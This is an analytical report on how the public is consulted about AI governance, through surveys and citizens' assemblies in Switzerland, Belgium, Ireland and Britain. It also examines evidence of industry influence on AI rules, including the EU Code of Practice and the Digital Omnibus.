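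People who cite polls also choose which results to use. Austin argues that the public has no say in how AI is governed, citing the 86 per cent figure and a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction. The pause got more support although it is the more drastic measure, perhaps because Americans also dislike data centres for other reasons. Austin does not mention how few Americans trust the government to regulate AI well, a figure that a lobbyist for self-regulation would probably cite first.

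## Citizens' assemblies and juries on AI

Organisers of citizens' assemblies draw members by lot from volunteers. The members spend several days hearing experts and debating before they decide, whereas a survey respondent has about a minute to decide whether firms or governments should write the rules for AI. Between 2023 and 2025, organisers in Britain, Belgium, Ireland and Switzerland convened groups of 11 to 60 people to discuss AI. The British, Irish and Swiss groups all wanted binding rules of some kind, but only the Irish jury centred its recommendations on them.

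### Surveyed and deliberated opinion in one region

In November 2025 the AI Center of EPFL, a federal technology university in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva convened an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland. They also surveyed the region beforehand, which allows a rare comparison between a survey and an assembly. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Each person received a letter inviting them to fill in a short online questionnaire, which also asked whether they would spend four days in an assembly. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing and available. That is 2.5 per cent of the people contacted, a normal rate for an assembly.

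Volunteers first had to answer questions about AI, which probably put off people with little interest in it. The organisers then chose 40 members in a weighted lottery, with targets for age, sex, education and political position.

| | Survey respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Members (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Left (0–3 on a scale of 0 to 10) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
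| Centre (4–7) | 63.0% | 65.8% | 62.2% |
| Right (8–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The volunteers were better educated and less right-wing than the survey respondents as a whole. The lottery only partly corrected the political skew, raising the right's share slightly, and it left the members with a smaller share of graduates than the survey had. Only 37 members gave their political position, and three of them (8.1 per cent) were on the right, one fewer than would have matched the survey. The questionnaire had also asked how familiar people were with AI and how they felt about it, but the organisers set no target for either, so a skew in interest could have remained after the lottery.

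The assembly met over two weekends. On the first, it heard from experts and two members of the national parliament, and agreed on eight clusters of issues. On the second, it narrowed these to five, split into five groups and drafted proposals, which the full assembly then discussed and, where necessary, voted on.

By the organisers' count, the members approved 20 proposals. Ten are addressed to policymakers and the rest to society at large. Three of the ten clearly call for binding law: a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, stronger copyright protection, and legislation on good practice with an independent body to audit compliance. The other seven concern institutions, money and support, such as a federal AI office, research funding, help for people changing careers and a task force on cybercrime.

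This mix is partly due to the format. The organisers asked for proposals to both society and policymakers on every issue, so about half were bound to be something other than legislation, whatever the members thought of regulation.

### What changed between the survey and the assembly

In the survey, 70 per cent wanted public authorities to regulate AI development strictly, and 12 per cent disagreed. Asked who should bear main responsibility for governing AI, 31 per cent chose the Swiss government, 6 per cent chose technology companies and 27 per cent did not know. The assembly also favoured public regulation, proposing a federal office and an audit body, so several days of discussion did not turn its members towards self-regulation.

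The priorities differ more. Respondents could choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. The EPFL AI Center gives most results as shares of all choices, but it also reports that 68 per cent of respondents chose privacy, so readers can convert the other figures to shares of respondents.

| Priority | Respondents who chose it | Treatment by the assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and personal data | 68% | Part of the issue on responsible practices |
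| Ethical guidelines and transparency | About 41% | Issues on responsible practices and on labelling |
| Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI | About 40% | No issue of its own; the preamble asks for limits on autonomous decisions by AI |
| Preventing unemployment and supporting workers | About 17% | An issue of its own, including the tax on providers |
| Economic considerations | About 12% | No issue of its own |
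| Equal access | About 10% | Part of the issue on access and education |

The prominence of jobs doesn't necessarily mean the members changed their minds, because they had five issues to fill and the survey respondents had two choices each. That difference doesn't as easily explain why the assembly gave no issue to dangerous AI, which ranked third in the survey, but made equal access, which ranked last, part of one.

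The choice of speakers may have contributed to this. Critics of assemblies object that the organiser chooses the witnesses and so decides what members think about. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center and one of the organisers, gave the main briefing and spoke again the next day. His first talk covered the history of AI, how it works, the data, computing power and energy it needs, open models and Swiss projects. The two politicians spoke about digital sovereignty, governance, data security and regulation. Loss of control over AI is not among the listed subjects. The members could have raised it themselves, though. One of the eight original clusters was not kept as a separate issue, and the report does not name it.

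The assembly also made a recommendation that suited its organiser, EPFL. It asked for lasting funds for AI research and named as possible recipients EPFL and Apertus, an open Swiss language model that EPFL helped to build. Members may have picked up this idea from the briefing, or they may already have trusted universities. In the survey, before anyone had heard a speaker, 57 per cent of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies. The first figure may be too high, because people who distrust universities may have ignored a university's questionnaire.

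In the exit survey, members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. This suggests that they didn't feel pushed, but members can't easily notice when the organisers have left out a witness.

The members also left with a more favourable view of AI, by a statistically significant margin, and summed up their attitude as "good servant, bad master". They may have deferred to an AI professor, or they may have learned something. Deference does not explain all of the results, since the members also proposed funding sports clubs and amateur theatre so that people keep meeting in person, which is unlikely to have come from a computer science lecture.

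A group can end up with a softer measure even when the public would accept a stricter one. Ninety per cent of survey respondents agreed that AI systems should always tell people when they are dealing with a machine, and 2 per cent disagreed, but the assembly proposed a label for work made by humans. A disclosure rule would put the burden on AI companies, while the label would make human authors prove that they are human. The group that drafted the proposal probably had about eight members and a few hours, and may not have considered who would bear the burden.

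No government or parliament commissioned the assembly, so no official had promised to respond to its proposals. The EPFL AI Center, which paid for the assembly together with the Mercator foundation in Switzerland, describes the proposals as a basis for further political discussion.

### A Belgian panel with an open question

Belgium's government convened its own panel on AI during its presidency of the Council of the EU in early 2024. It invited 16,200 people, and more than 1,000 registered an interest. Wetherall-Grujić (2024), in *How Belgium is Giving Citizens a Say on AI*, reports that the organisers chose 60 of them to reflect the population. However, they reserved a third of the places for people aged 16 to 24, far more than their share of the population, on the grounds that AI will affect the young most.

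The panel met for three weekends between February and April. The organisers let the members choose the subjects instead of asking them about a particular law. The members chose six: the environment, defence and security, health, the EU's place in the world, work and education, and democracy and the media. The organisers planned for the members to present their conclusions to policymakers, companies and civil society groups in May.

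This mandate left the panel little room to demand specific binding rules. The panel also came too late to influence the AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in March, between the panel's first and second weekends. The organisers wanted to shape a vision for later policy. Organiser Maarten Demarsin said it would be an "amazing success" if the EU took the findings into account in its strategy or if a later presidency held an assembly of its own.

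Some critics object that assemblies give a few unelected people power that belongs to parliaments. Wetherall-Grujić reports that such arguments contributed to the British Labour Party's decision in 2024 to drop a plan to use assemblies. Most assemblies, including Belgium's, only advise, which answers the objection but also means that a government can ignore the result. An assembly whose advice bound parliament would have more influence, but the objection to it would be stronger.

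Jonathan Moskovic, who sat on the panel's oversight committee, argues that democracy should assume that "nothing is too complex for citizens to have a say on", provided they have enough time and good methods. The subjects chosen in Belgium fit this view fairly well, because people can judge what a model should do in a school without understanding how it works. They would need more help to decide whether a company may certify its own system.

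### An Irish jury that wanted a regulator

In Ireland, a jury of 24 people chosen to represent the population considered AI in healthcare between September and December 2024. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* reports that the jurors made 25 recommendations. They wanted a statutory regulator to set and enforce standards, oversee licensing, publish compliance reports and impose penalties for breaches. They also wanted a separate independent commissioner to handle public complaints, and contingency plans for AI failures.

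IPPOSI, the Irish Platform for Patient Organisations, Science and Industry, organised the jury. It brings patient groups together with researchers and companies, but the jury's recommendations were still firm. The narrow focus on healthcare may have helped. People already expect the state to license doctors and medicines, and a regulator with penalties is a familiar answer in healthcare, while a jury on AI in general has no such model to copy.

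In its report, the jury asked for a statutory regulator, but IPPOSI's chair, Joan Johnston, called more broadly for a national strategy on AI in healthcare that reflects the jurors' priorities. Such a strategy could include the regulator, but a minister could also publish one without it and claim to have responded.

The government published a national digital and AI strategy with 90 deliverables in February 2026. In a parliamentary debate on 16 June, the Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, described extensive consultation of stakeholders on the strategy (Oireachtas, 2026). His opening answer did not mention the jury, and in it he committed to keep pressing for simpler digital rules in the EU.

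### Eleven people at the AI Fringe

The smallest of the four groups, the People's Panel on AI, met in London from 30 October to 3 November 2023, the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit. The campaign organisation Connected by Data ran the panel at the AI Fringe, a series of public events around the summit. Eleven people from across the country attended selected Fringe sessions, questioned experts, tried generative AI tools and discussed what they had learned with facilitators.

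The panel produced seven recommendations, including a global governing body for AI, training for workers that employers might help to fund, and a tamper-proof record of what AI systems do, like an aircraft's flight recorder, that investigators could open when things go wrong. In discussion, members asked for binding law with consequences for companies that break it, and wondered why the UK wasn't following the EU, but they didn't state this outright in any of the seven recommendations. Comparing only the final lists of recommendations would therefore greatly understate the panel's interest in binding law.

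Two of the seven call for citizens to have a larger role, and one of these would keep the panel itself going. The stakeholder assembly in Edinburgh also asked for a permanent citizens' assembly, and the Swiss proposals mention citizens' assemblies as one way to check that strategies are working. People who have just enjoyed taking part may well want others to have the same chance, but organisers who campaign for participation may also steer groups towards asking for it.

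The panel could have deferred to industry or to its critics. Google DeepMind, Accenture and Workday were among the Fringe's partners, and a facilitator reported that several members left less afraid of AI and more positive about it. But civil society groups at the Fringe argued that voluntary codes do not make companies put safety first, and the panel similarly wanted laws with penalties. Members' views probably depended more on which speakers they heard, and how convincing those speakers were, than on any general tendency to defer to experts.

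Chance also matters a great deal in a group of only eleven members. The table shows the margin of error for a view held by half of the members, assuming that each group is a simple random sample. That assumption is generous because it ignores the effect of volunteering.

| Group | Members | Time | Margin of error | Chance that nobody holds a view shared by 1 in 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK panel, 2023 | 11 | 5 days | ±30 points | 57% |
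| Irish jury, 2024 | 24 | September to December | ±20 points | 29% |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | 40 | 4 days | ±15 points | 13% |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | 60 | 3 weekends | ±13 points | 5% |
| Swiss survey, 2025 | 734 | A few minutes | ±4 points | Almost 0% |

A bare majority on any of these panels is therefore almost no evidence of national opinion. Defenders reply that a panel exists to work out proposals and reasons, not to measure how many people hold each view. Agreement can also be informative in a small group. If all eleven members of a random sample support something, we can be fairly confident that at least three-quarters of the population would support it under the same conditions.

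That calculation assumes that the eleven reached their views independently, but panel members spend a week talking to one another. One persuasive member or facilitator could sway the whole group. To find out how much of the result was luck, organisers would have to run several panels on the same question with the same briefing. The AI Fringe accepts part of this criticism, noting that no single group can speak for the whole public and that the members did not agree on every point.

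In February 2024, the British government responded to the consultation on its AI plans. The Fringe's organisers were encouraged that the response took up some of the issues raised that week, such as bias, privacy and skills, though many organisations had raised them too. The government kept its AI principles non-statutory, so the panel did not get the binding law it had asked for.

### When an AI company pays

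Technology companies have started their own participation projects, as Wetherall-Grujić notes. For its October 2023 Community Forum on generative AI, Meta commissioned a Deliberative Poll from Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should give advice and interact with their users.

This design is better than that of the four panels in some respects. The sample is large enough for percentages to be meaningful, the poll measures opinions before and after discussion, and Meta can act on the answers without waiting for a parliament.

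The sponsor mainly affects what participants are asked and who receives their answers. When a company asks participants how its chatbot should behave, they are advising the company, and anything it adopts as a result is self-regulation. A participant who thinks a regulator should decide has no obvious opportunity to say so. Suppose 70 per cent of participants want strict public oversight, as in the Swiss survey, but they spend the weekend choosing between versions of a chatbot feature. The company can truthfully report that most of them support one version, and the report will not show that they want oversight.

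The same participants with the same briefing might well have asked for a law if a parliament had asked them, so the forum is weak evidence about whether industry money changes people's opinions. It shows that a fair lottery cannot make up for a narrow mandate. The Swiss assembly also had a sponsor with an interest, but its members could choose their own issues and propose a tax on AI providers.

### The Irish parliament asks for an assembly

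Ireland has used citizens' assemblies more than almost any other country, and its politicians have repeatedly asked for one on AI. In December 2025, a parliamentary committee on AI made 85 recommendations, including a citizens' assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025). The committee repeated the call in its second report in June 2026. Its vice chair, James Geoghegan, whose party is in government, argued that earlier assemblies had "generated real momentum for action" and that AI would change every sector of the economy, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

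Geoghegan has a good precedent in Ireland's citizens' assembly of 2016 to 2018, which recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion. Voters did so in a 2018 referendum. But abortion was a single question that politicians wanted help with, and the constitution required a referendum to settle it. An assembly on AI would cover topics from hospital software to unemployment, and much of the relevant law comes from the EU.

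Cost is a further objection. Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025) gives what the Taoiseach's department spent on five assemblies.

| Assembly | Cost |
|---|---|
| 2016–2018 assembly | €2.05 million |
| Drugs use | €1.64 million |
| Gender equality | €1.50 million |
| Biodiversity loss | €0.95 million (part of the staff cost excluded) |
| Dublin | €0.66 million (part of the staff cost excluded) |

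A one-day roundtable costs a small fraction of this. The 2016–2018 assembly looks cheaper per subject, however, because it covered five, at about €0.41 million each. If a government expects AI to transform the whole economy, the price is a weak reason to refuse an assembly, though a ministry with a deadline might reasonably object to the months it takes.

Only the two houses of parliament can set up a national assembly, which they do by passing resolutions, and the assembly then works independently of the government. An assembly on AI would therefore have a firmer standing than any of the four earlier groups had.

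The government has announced other plans. The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee on regulation and impact* (2026) reported in October on plans for a committee of ministers. The next day, The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about 'displacement' in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026) reported that Martin had announced a forum in which the government, trade unions and employers would examine AI's effects on the workplace. He had told parliament about the proposal a week after the committee's second report. Both bodies are faster to set up than an assembly. In the forum, people who are neither employers nor union members, such as students and the self-employed, would depend on others to raise their concerns.

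The Department of Enterprise's *National Youth Assembly on Artificial Intelligence Report* sets out the recommendations that young people presented to a minister, Dara Calleary.

### An assembly as a witness between rivals

Some defenders want assemblies to do more than advise a single government. In the essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that a global citizens' assembly could help slow the race to build the most powerful AI systems. It would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

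The essay starts in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower progress and promised outside evaluators continuing access to the company's systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise within hours. Landemore and Tang argue that such statements can't stop the race, because each company and country fears its rivals will carry on.

They compare the situation to the "stag hunt" in game theory. Hunters who all cooperate catch a stag, the best result for everyone, but any of them can settle for catching a hare alone, and then the others go hungry. Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 4 to each of two countries, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A country that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* expects 4*p* from slowing down and 3 from racing, so it should slow down only if *p* is above three-quarters.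 Both countries can slow down without changing their goals if each is confident enough that the other will too.

According to Landemore and Tang, that confidence requires verification and a witness every side believes. Evaluators can do some of the verification, but a rival government has little reason to trust their reports, because companies hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds. An assembly picked by neither the companies nor the governments would be harder to dismiss as working for one of them.

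The proposal depends on the AI race being a stag hunt, in which each government prefers a joint slowdown to being ahead. If a government values being ahead at 5 and a joint slowdown at 4, it will race even when it is certain that its rival will stop, and no witness can help. Landemore and Tang deny that the race has these payoffs, but leaders in Washington or Beijing may see it differently.

Members of a global assembly would also depend on evaluators for facts and on organisers for witnesses. In Lausanne, members did not seem troubled that a professor from the host institution gave the main briefing. But in an assembly on the balance of power between the United States and China, each government would examine every speaker and source of funds. Members from authoritarian countries might not feel free to disagree with their governments in front of others.

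Tang also discussed assemblies with the legal scholar Kevin Frazier in October. In his introduction to the interview, *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) writes that demand for AI regulation has surged, but polls give only broad indications of what kind of regulation people want and who should be responsible for it. This is a more modest case for assemblies, and the Swiss evidence partly supports it. In the survey, 27 per cent of respondents did not know who should govern AI, while the 40 assembly members settled on a federal office and an independent audit body.

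### The campaign for a citizens' track at the UN

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, describing it as a platform for governments and "relevant stakeholders" (United Nations, 2026). In practice, these stakeholders are organisations, so an ordinary person can take part only through a company, a university or a campaign group.

Connected by Data, which had run the British panel, wanted to add a way for the public to take part. Its *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026) cites a precedent from climate policy, a global citizens' track that campaigners launched at the COP30 summit in 2025. Davies's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) urged the Dialogue to build on people's desire to join the debate.

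The campaigners published a white paper on the opening day. According to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026), the white paper asks for engagement that starts from global institutions, community assemblies that start locally, and "docking points" that connect the two. A docking point is a place in the official process where negotiators commit to hearing and considering what assemblies have concluded. It is meant to prevent officials from receiving recommendations and doing nothing, as they could with all four earlier groups.

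According to Davies's summary in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, the white paper also argues that participation makes governance more resistant to capture. A lottery makes it hard for a company to place its employees among the members, but the company can still offer speakers, pay for events or publish the research that the briefings draw on. A local group that invites its own members to an assembly loses the protection of the lottery. No study has tested whether assemblies on AI resist industry influence better than expert groups do.

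More than 3,000 people attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, including delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the official summary's recurring themes, which include human rights, the protection of children, gaps in access to AI and cooperation among many kinds of stakeholders, but not a citizens' track.

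The campaign's website, Citizens' Track on AI, lists about 30 supporting organisations. At the end of July, the campaign published recommendations for the next Dialogue. In September it began designing a toolkit that would let local groups run their own assemblies.

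## How industry influence works: interviews and case studies

Companies without a seat on any advisory group can still meet officials privately, hire a senator's former aide, pay for research, or publish their own safety policy and hope that lawmakers copy it. Little of this leaves a public record, so researchers have interviewed people who watch the process closely, collected news reports, and compared successive drafts of individual texts.

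### What policy experts have seen

Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The questions were mainly about US policy on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that people can use for many tasks. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a company developing such systems, so the results are the views of informed outsiders.

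In this study, regulatory capture means that industry influence on policymakers led to a policy that goes against the public interest. A good law that companies helped to write is therefore not capture. The definition is hard to apply because the experts interviewed disagreed about what the public interest requires. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but the experts named 14 goals in all, including innovation, competitiveness and giving communities more power. If companies lobbied successfully for a rule that sped up innovation but made AI somewhat less safe, one expert might call it capture and another might call it good policy.

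Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies, duties placed on businesses that use AI instead of on its developers, and a government that settles for self-regulation. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the outcome that Stigler's theory emphasises. One of the three thought that AI companies had no such goal yet, because they had not managed to commercialise their products. Another thought that regulatory barriers add little when training a model costs a billion dollars. The point about commercialisation applied in early 2024 but may no longer hold.

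The researchers also asked which channels of influence mattered most.

| Channel | Interviews that named it (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose the US an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs, or giving them computing power they cannot afford |
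| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data while publicising responsible uses |
| Status | 7 | Politicians adopting the views of executives they admire |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles or co-hosting media events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | An investment firm's promise to fund candidates who oppose "misguided" regulation |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delaying the work of standards bodies |
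| Information overload | 1 | Sending many comments on a draft framework |

The sample was small and not random, and the interviewer showed the experts a list of channels before asking which mattered. The counts therefore rank what outsiders worry about and do not show how often any channel changes a rule. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were uneasy about how much influence companies had.

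Agenda-setting is the channel most closely tied to soft law. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy on how it would test and secure more powerful models, and several companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. One expert thought such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation. Legislators may start from what companies already do, just as standards committees sometimes start from a company's internal policy. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial, so an agenda set by companies is not necessarily bad.

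Wagner's theory of information capture would predict more concern about companies overloading officials with detail, but only one expert mentioned this. Nine described companies revealing too little or only what suited them. Overload may have come up so rarely because hardly any AI rules had reached the stage of long technical consultations by early 2024. Limits on the length of comments would help against overload, but a duty to report is needed when companies withhold information.

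Some examples involve people changing jobs. Two experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French official known for criticising the technology industry, who joined the French AI start-up Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company. Another recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, had moved to Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first AI Insight Forum, an invited expert group that Schumer organised. Microsoft might have received two seats anyway, but counting the forum's members would not reveal this connection.

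In other examples, influence and help are hard to separate. Companies fund some technical advisers in Congress. A former congressional staffer said that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. The advisers may be preventing unworkable laws, steering politicians away from strict ones, or both.

### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, tried to catalogue the tactics of large AI companies more completely. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports, and the team drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture in five categories:

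- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations
- conflicting involvement, such as officials who own shares in companies they regulate
- market influence, such as organising small firms to oppose a policy
- elusion of law, such as ignoring or misreading privacy and copyright law
- influence on knowledge and public debate, such as sponsoring research or exaggerating what AI can do

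The researchers then applied the list to 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection they had compiled. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the international AI summits and the final negotiations on the AI Act. Two team members read each article independently and then agreed on the labels. They found 249 instances of capture mechanisms. All 25 articles from the researchers' collection and 64 of the 75 Reuters articles contained at least one.

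The choice of articles made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles the researchers collected themselves but in 3 per cent of the Reuters sample. The revolving door between government and industry appeared in 24 per cent and 5 per cent respectively. Reuters reporters may rarely see lobbying, and people who collect articles about capture will tend to save the clearest cases, so neither sample gives a reliable estimate of how common lobbying is.

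The labels also required much interpretation. Before conferring, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, some of the same for 44 and none of the same for 35. They resolved these differences through discussion, but another team using the same list might choose different labels.

Wei and colleagues use "capture" far more narrowly than Birhane and colleagues, whose most common category outside public debate was elusion of law. For example, a company that trains a model on books without permission may be breaking copyright law, but Wei and colleagues would not call this capture unless the company also secured a harmful policy. The 249 instances that Birhane and colleagues count are better read as conduct they consider part of capture or a step towards it.

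In 49 of the articles, the team found someone justifying the conduct with a recurring argument, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or that it is red tape (15). Calls for self-regulation were among the less common arguments. At least in the press, opponents of regulation seem to argue for fewer rules more often than for voluntary ones.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show any effect of the mechanisms on regulation, but they still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. That conclusion depends on evidence from elsewhere, such as what happened to particular texts.

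### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Euronews (2025) reports that 13 experts appointed by the European Commission began drafting the EU's voluntary Code of Practice in September 2024, and that about 1,000 participants could give feedback in plenary sessions and workshops. Formally, this is one of the most open processes any government has run on AI.

According to Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, a small set of leading US companies whose models the Code covers also had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl made similar claims in a joint investigation in April 2025, based on interviews and lobby papers. CADE Project's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* names the companies as Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI.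 CADE Project and Euronews both reported on the joint investigation, so their articles do not independently confirm it.

Some separate contact is hard to avoid, because these companies have to carry out the measures and know how their models are tested. Exclusive access to a draft is harder to defend, because a charity cannot object to text it has not seen, and the drafters may have moved on by the time it sees it.

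The best evidence that companies wanted a weaker text is their own papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" that threatened AI innovation in the EU. The text did become weaker in at least one respect. Citing an article by three critics of the Code, Birhane and colleagues write that the drafters diluted it at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. The AI Act's stated purpose includes a high level of protection for fundamental rights, so this change moved the Code away from the aims of the law it supports.

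It is less certain that the companies caused the change. Meta's paper criticized the second draft, so it cannot explain anything the drafters had weakened before then, although other meetings might. The US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. Only records of the drafting could show whether the drafters softened the text because of Meta, because of the US government, or because they thought developers of general-purpose models cannot predict how every customer will affect people's rights.

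Participants outside industry had different views of the process. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some civil society groups accused the Commission's AI Office and the Code's architects of giving US companies privileged access. Others praised the process as inclusive but said that drafting moved too fast and required too much technical knowledge for people to follow. The second complaint resembles Wagner's concept of information capture.

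The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) calls the procedures flawed and says they favoured the AI industry. Authors still gained something from the final Code, which sets out five measures on copyright, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025). One is for companies to identify and respect rights holders' notices reserving their rights when collecting text and images from the web.

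Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had also complained to the Commission about conflicts of interest in the drafting. In June 2025 they took their complaint to the European Ombudsman, saying the Commission had failed to respond, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The Commission and the AI Board approved the Code that August. Its signatories include Amazon, one of the companies the critics had named, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*.

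The Commission needed those signatures, so a threat to walk away had some force, as it did with the ethics guidelines of the EU's expert group. The threat was weaker here, because a company that refuses to sign still has to obey the AI Act and show its compliance in another way. If the Commission softened the Code to win signatures, it struck a bargain, which is different from being persuaded or captured. Critics can still object that the public had no say in what the Commission conceded.

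### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, before all of the AI Act had taken effect, the Commission proposed amending it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package would also amend the Data Act, the rules on cookies and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The Commission aimed to cut compliance costs for businesses, with a projected saving of €5 billion by 2029.

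Muna Turki reports on the news site Netzpolitik's page *Digitaler Omnibus* that the Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment before making its proposal. An impact assessment normally sets out the alternatives, who would gain or lose, and what the people consulted had said. Without one, outsiders have a harder time tracing a provision to the person who asked for it. Turki also describes a study in which researchers at the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the proposal weakens employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used the GDPR's right of access to their data to defend their rights at work.

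EU lawmakers split the package and dealt with the AI part first. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave its final approval at the end of June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). *MARLA* (2026), a paper on regulatory learning under the AI Act, lists the resulting law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July.

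The public policy professor Philip Haynes summarises the changes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The new law delays some duties and simplifies others for smaller organisations, as many businesses had wanted. It also extends the restrictions on harmful uses of AI, such as non-consensual sexual deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse. A researcher who codes each reform as a win or a loss for industry would have to decide whether an extra ban that few large companies would openly oppose makes up for a delay that affects many of them.

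The part on data and privacy has moved more slowly. The member states agreed their position on it on 21 October 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents the position as a simplification, while Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) describes it as weakening privacy and opening personal data to AI training. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* also reports that the position would ease AI training, but adds that the Council kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. That definition determines which information the law covers, so a narrower one could have spared companies far more work than any single exemption. The Council was due to negotiate a final text with the Commission and the European Parliament next.

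Campaigners attribute the package to lobbying. The Dutch Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations (SOMO) estimates in *Innovation or irrelevance* that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025. Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to simplify the AI Act. When Corporate Europe Observatory accused technology companies and associations of lobbying to weaken human rights protections, nine of them, including Apple, TikTok and DigitalEurope, rejected its claims, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. Google and Meta did not respond.

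The Commission also had reasons of its own, since several high-profile reports, including one by the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi, had argued that EU regulation was too complex. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (Supramundane Agency, 2026), Robin Berjon accepts that argument but thinks that only a few of the data provisions simplify anything. A larger number, in Berjon's view, would work against the Commission's aims, because uncertain rules favour established companies that can absorb the cost. If Berjon is right, the package fails by the Commission's own standard. That would be better evidence of capture than a campaign group's disapproval, though bad drafting could also explain the failure.

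### An invitation-only summit in Dublin

Ireland chaired the Council during these negotiations. It planned an International AI Summit in Dublin for 14 October 2026, one week before the member states agreed their position on the data rules. Before the event, Carolan (2026) analysed its official agenda in *At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out*.

| Speakers on the agenda | Slots | Share of 45 |
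|---|---|---|
| Companies and business groups | 37 | 82% |
| Irish prime minister and ministers | 4 | 9% |
| European Commissioners | 3 | 7% |
| Trade unions | 1 | 2% |
| Civil society and academics | 0 | 0% |

The organisers expected about 1,500 guests and did not publish the guest list. They added the only trade union speaker after unions complained in July, and that speaker shared a ten-minute slot with an employers' group. A panel on health had speakers from three pharmaceutical companies and an Irish biotechnology firm, but nobody from a health authority or a patient group.

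The summit was not a consultation, because it had no mandate to advise on the Omnibus and did not have to agree on a text. Its agenda is only partial evidence of who had access to officials, because a company gains more from an hour with a minister than from a panel in front of 1,500 people. European and national officials would meet executives there just before the member states settled their position, while campaigners had to hold their own events elsewhere in the city.

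Companies may not need to lobby Ireland much, however. Carolan reports that Microsoft and Apple paid about 40 per cent of the country's corporate tax in the previous year. A finance minister who knows this can work out what would happen if they left, even if no executive mentions it. Such companies would then have about as much influence if the summit had 7 business speakers instead of 37.

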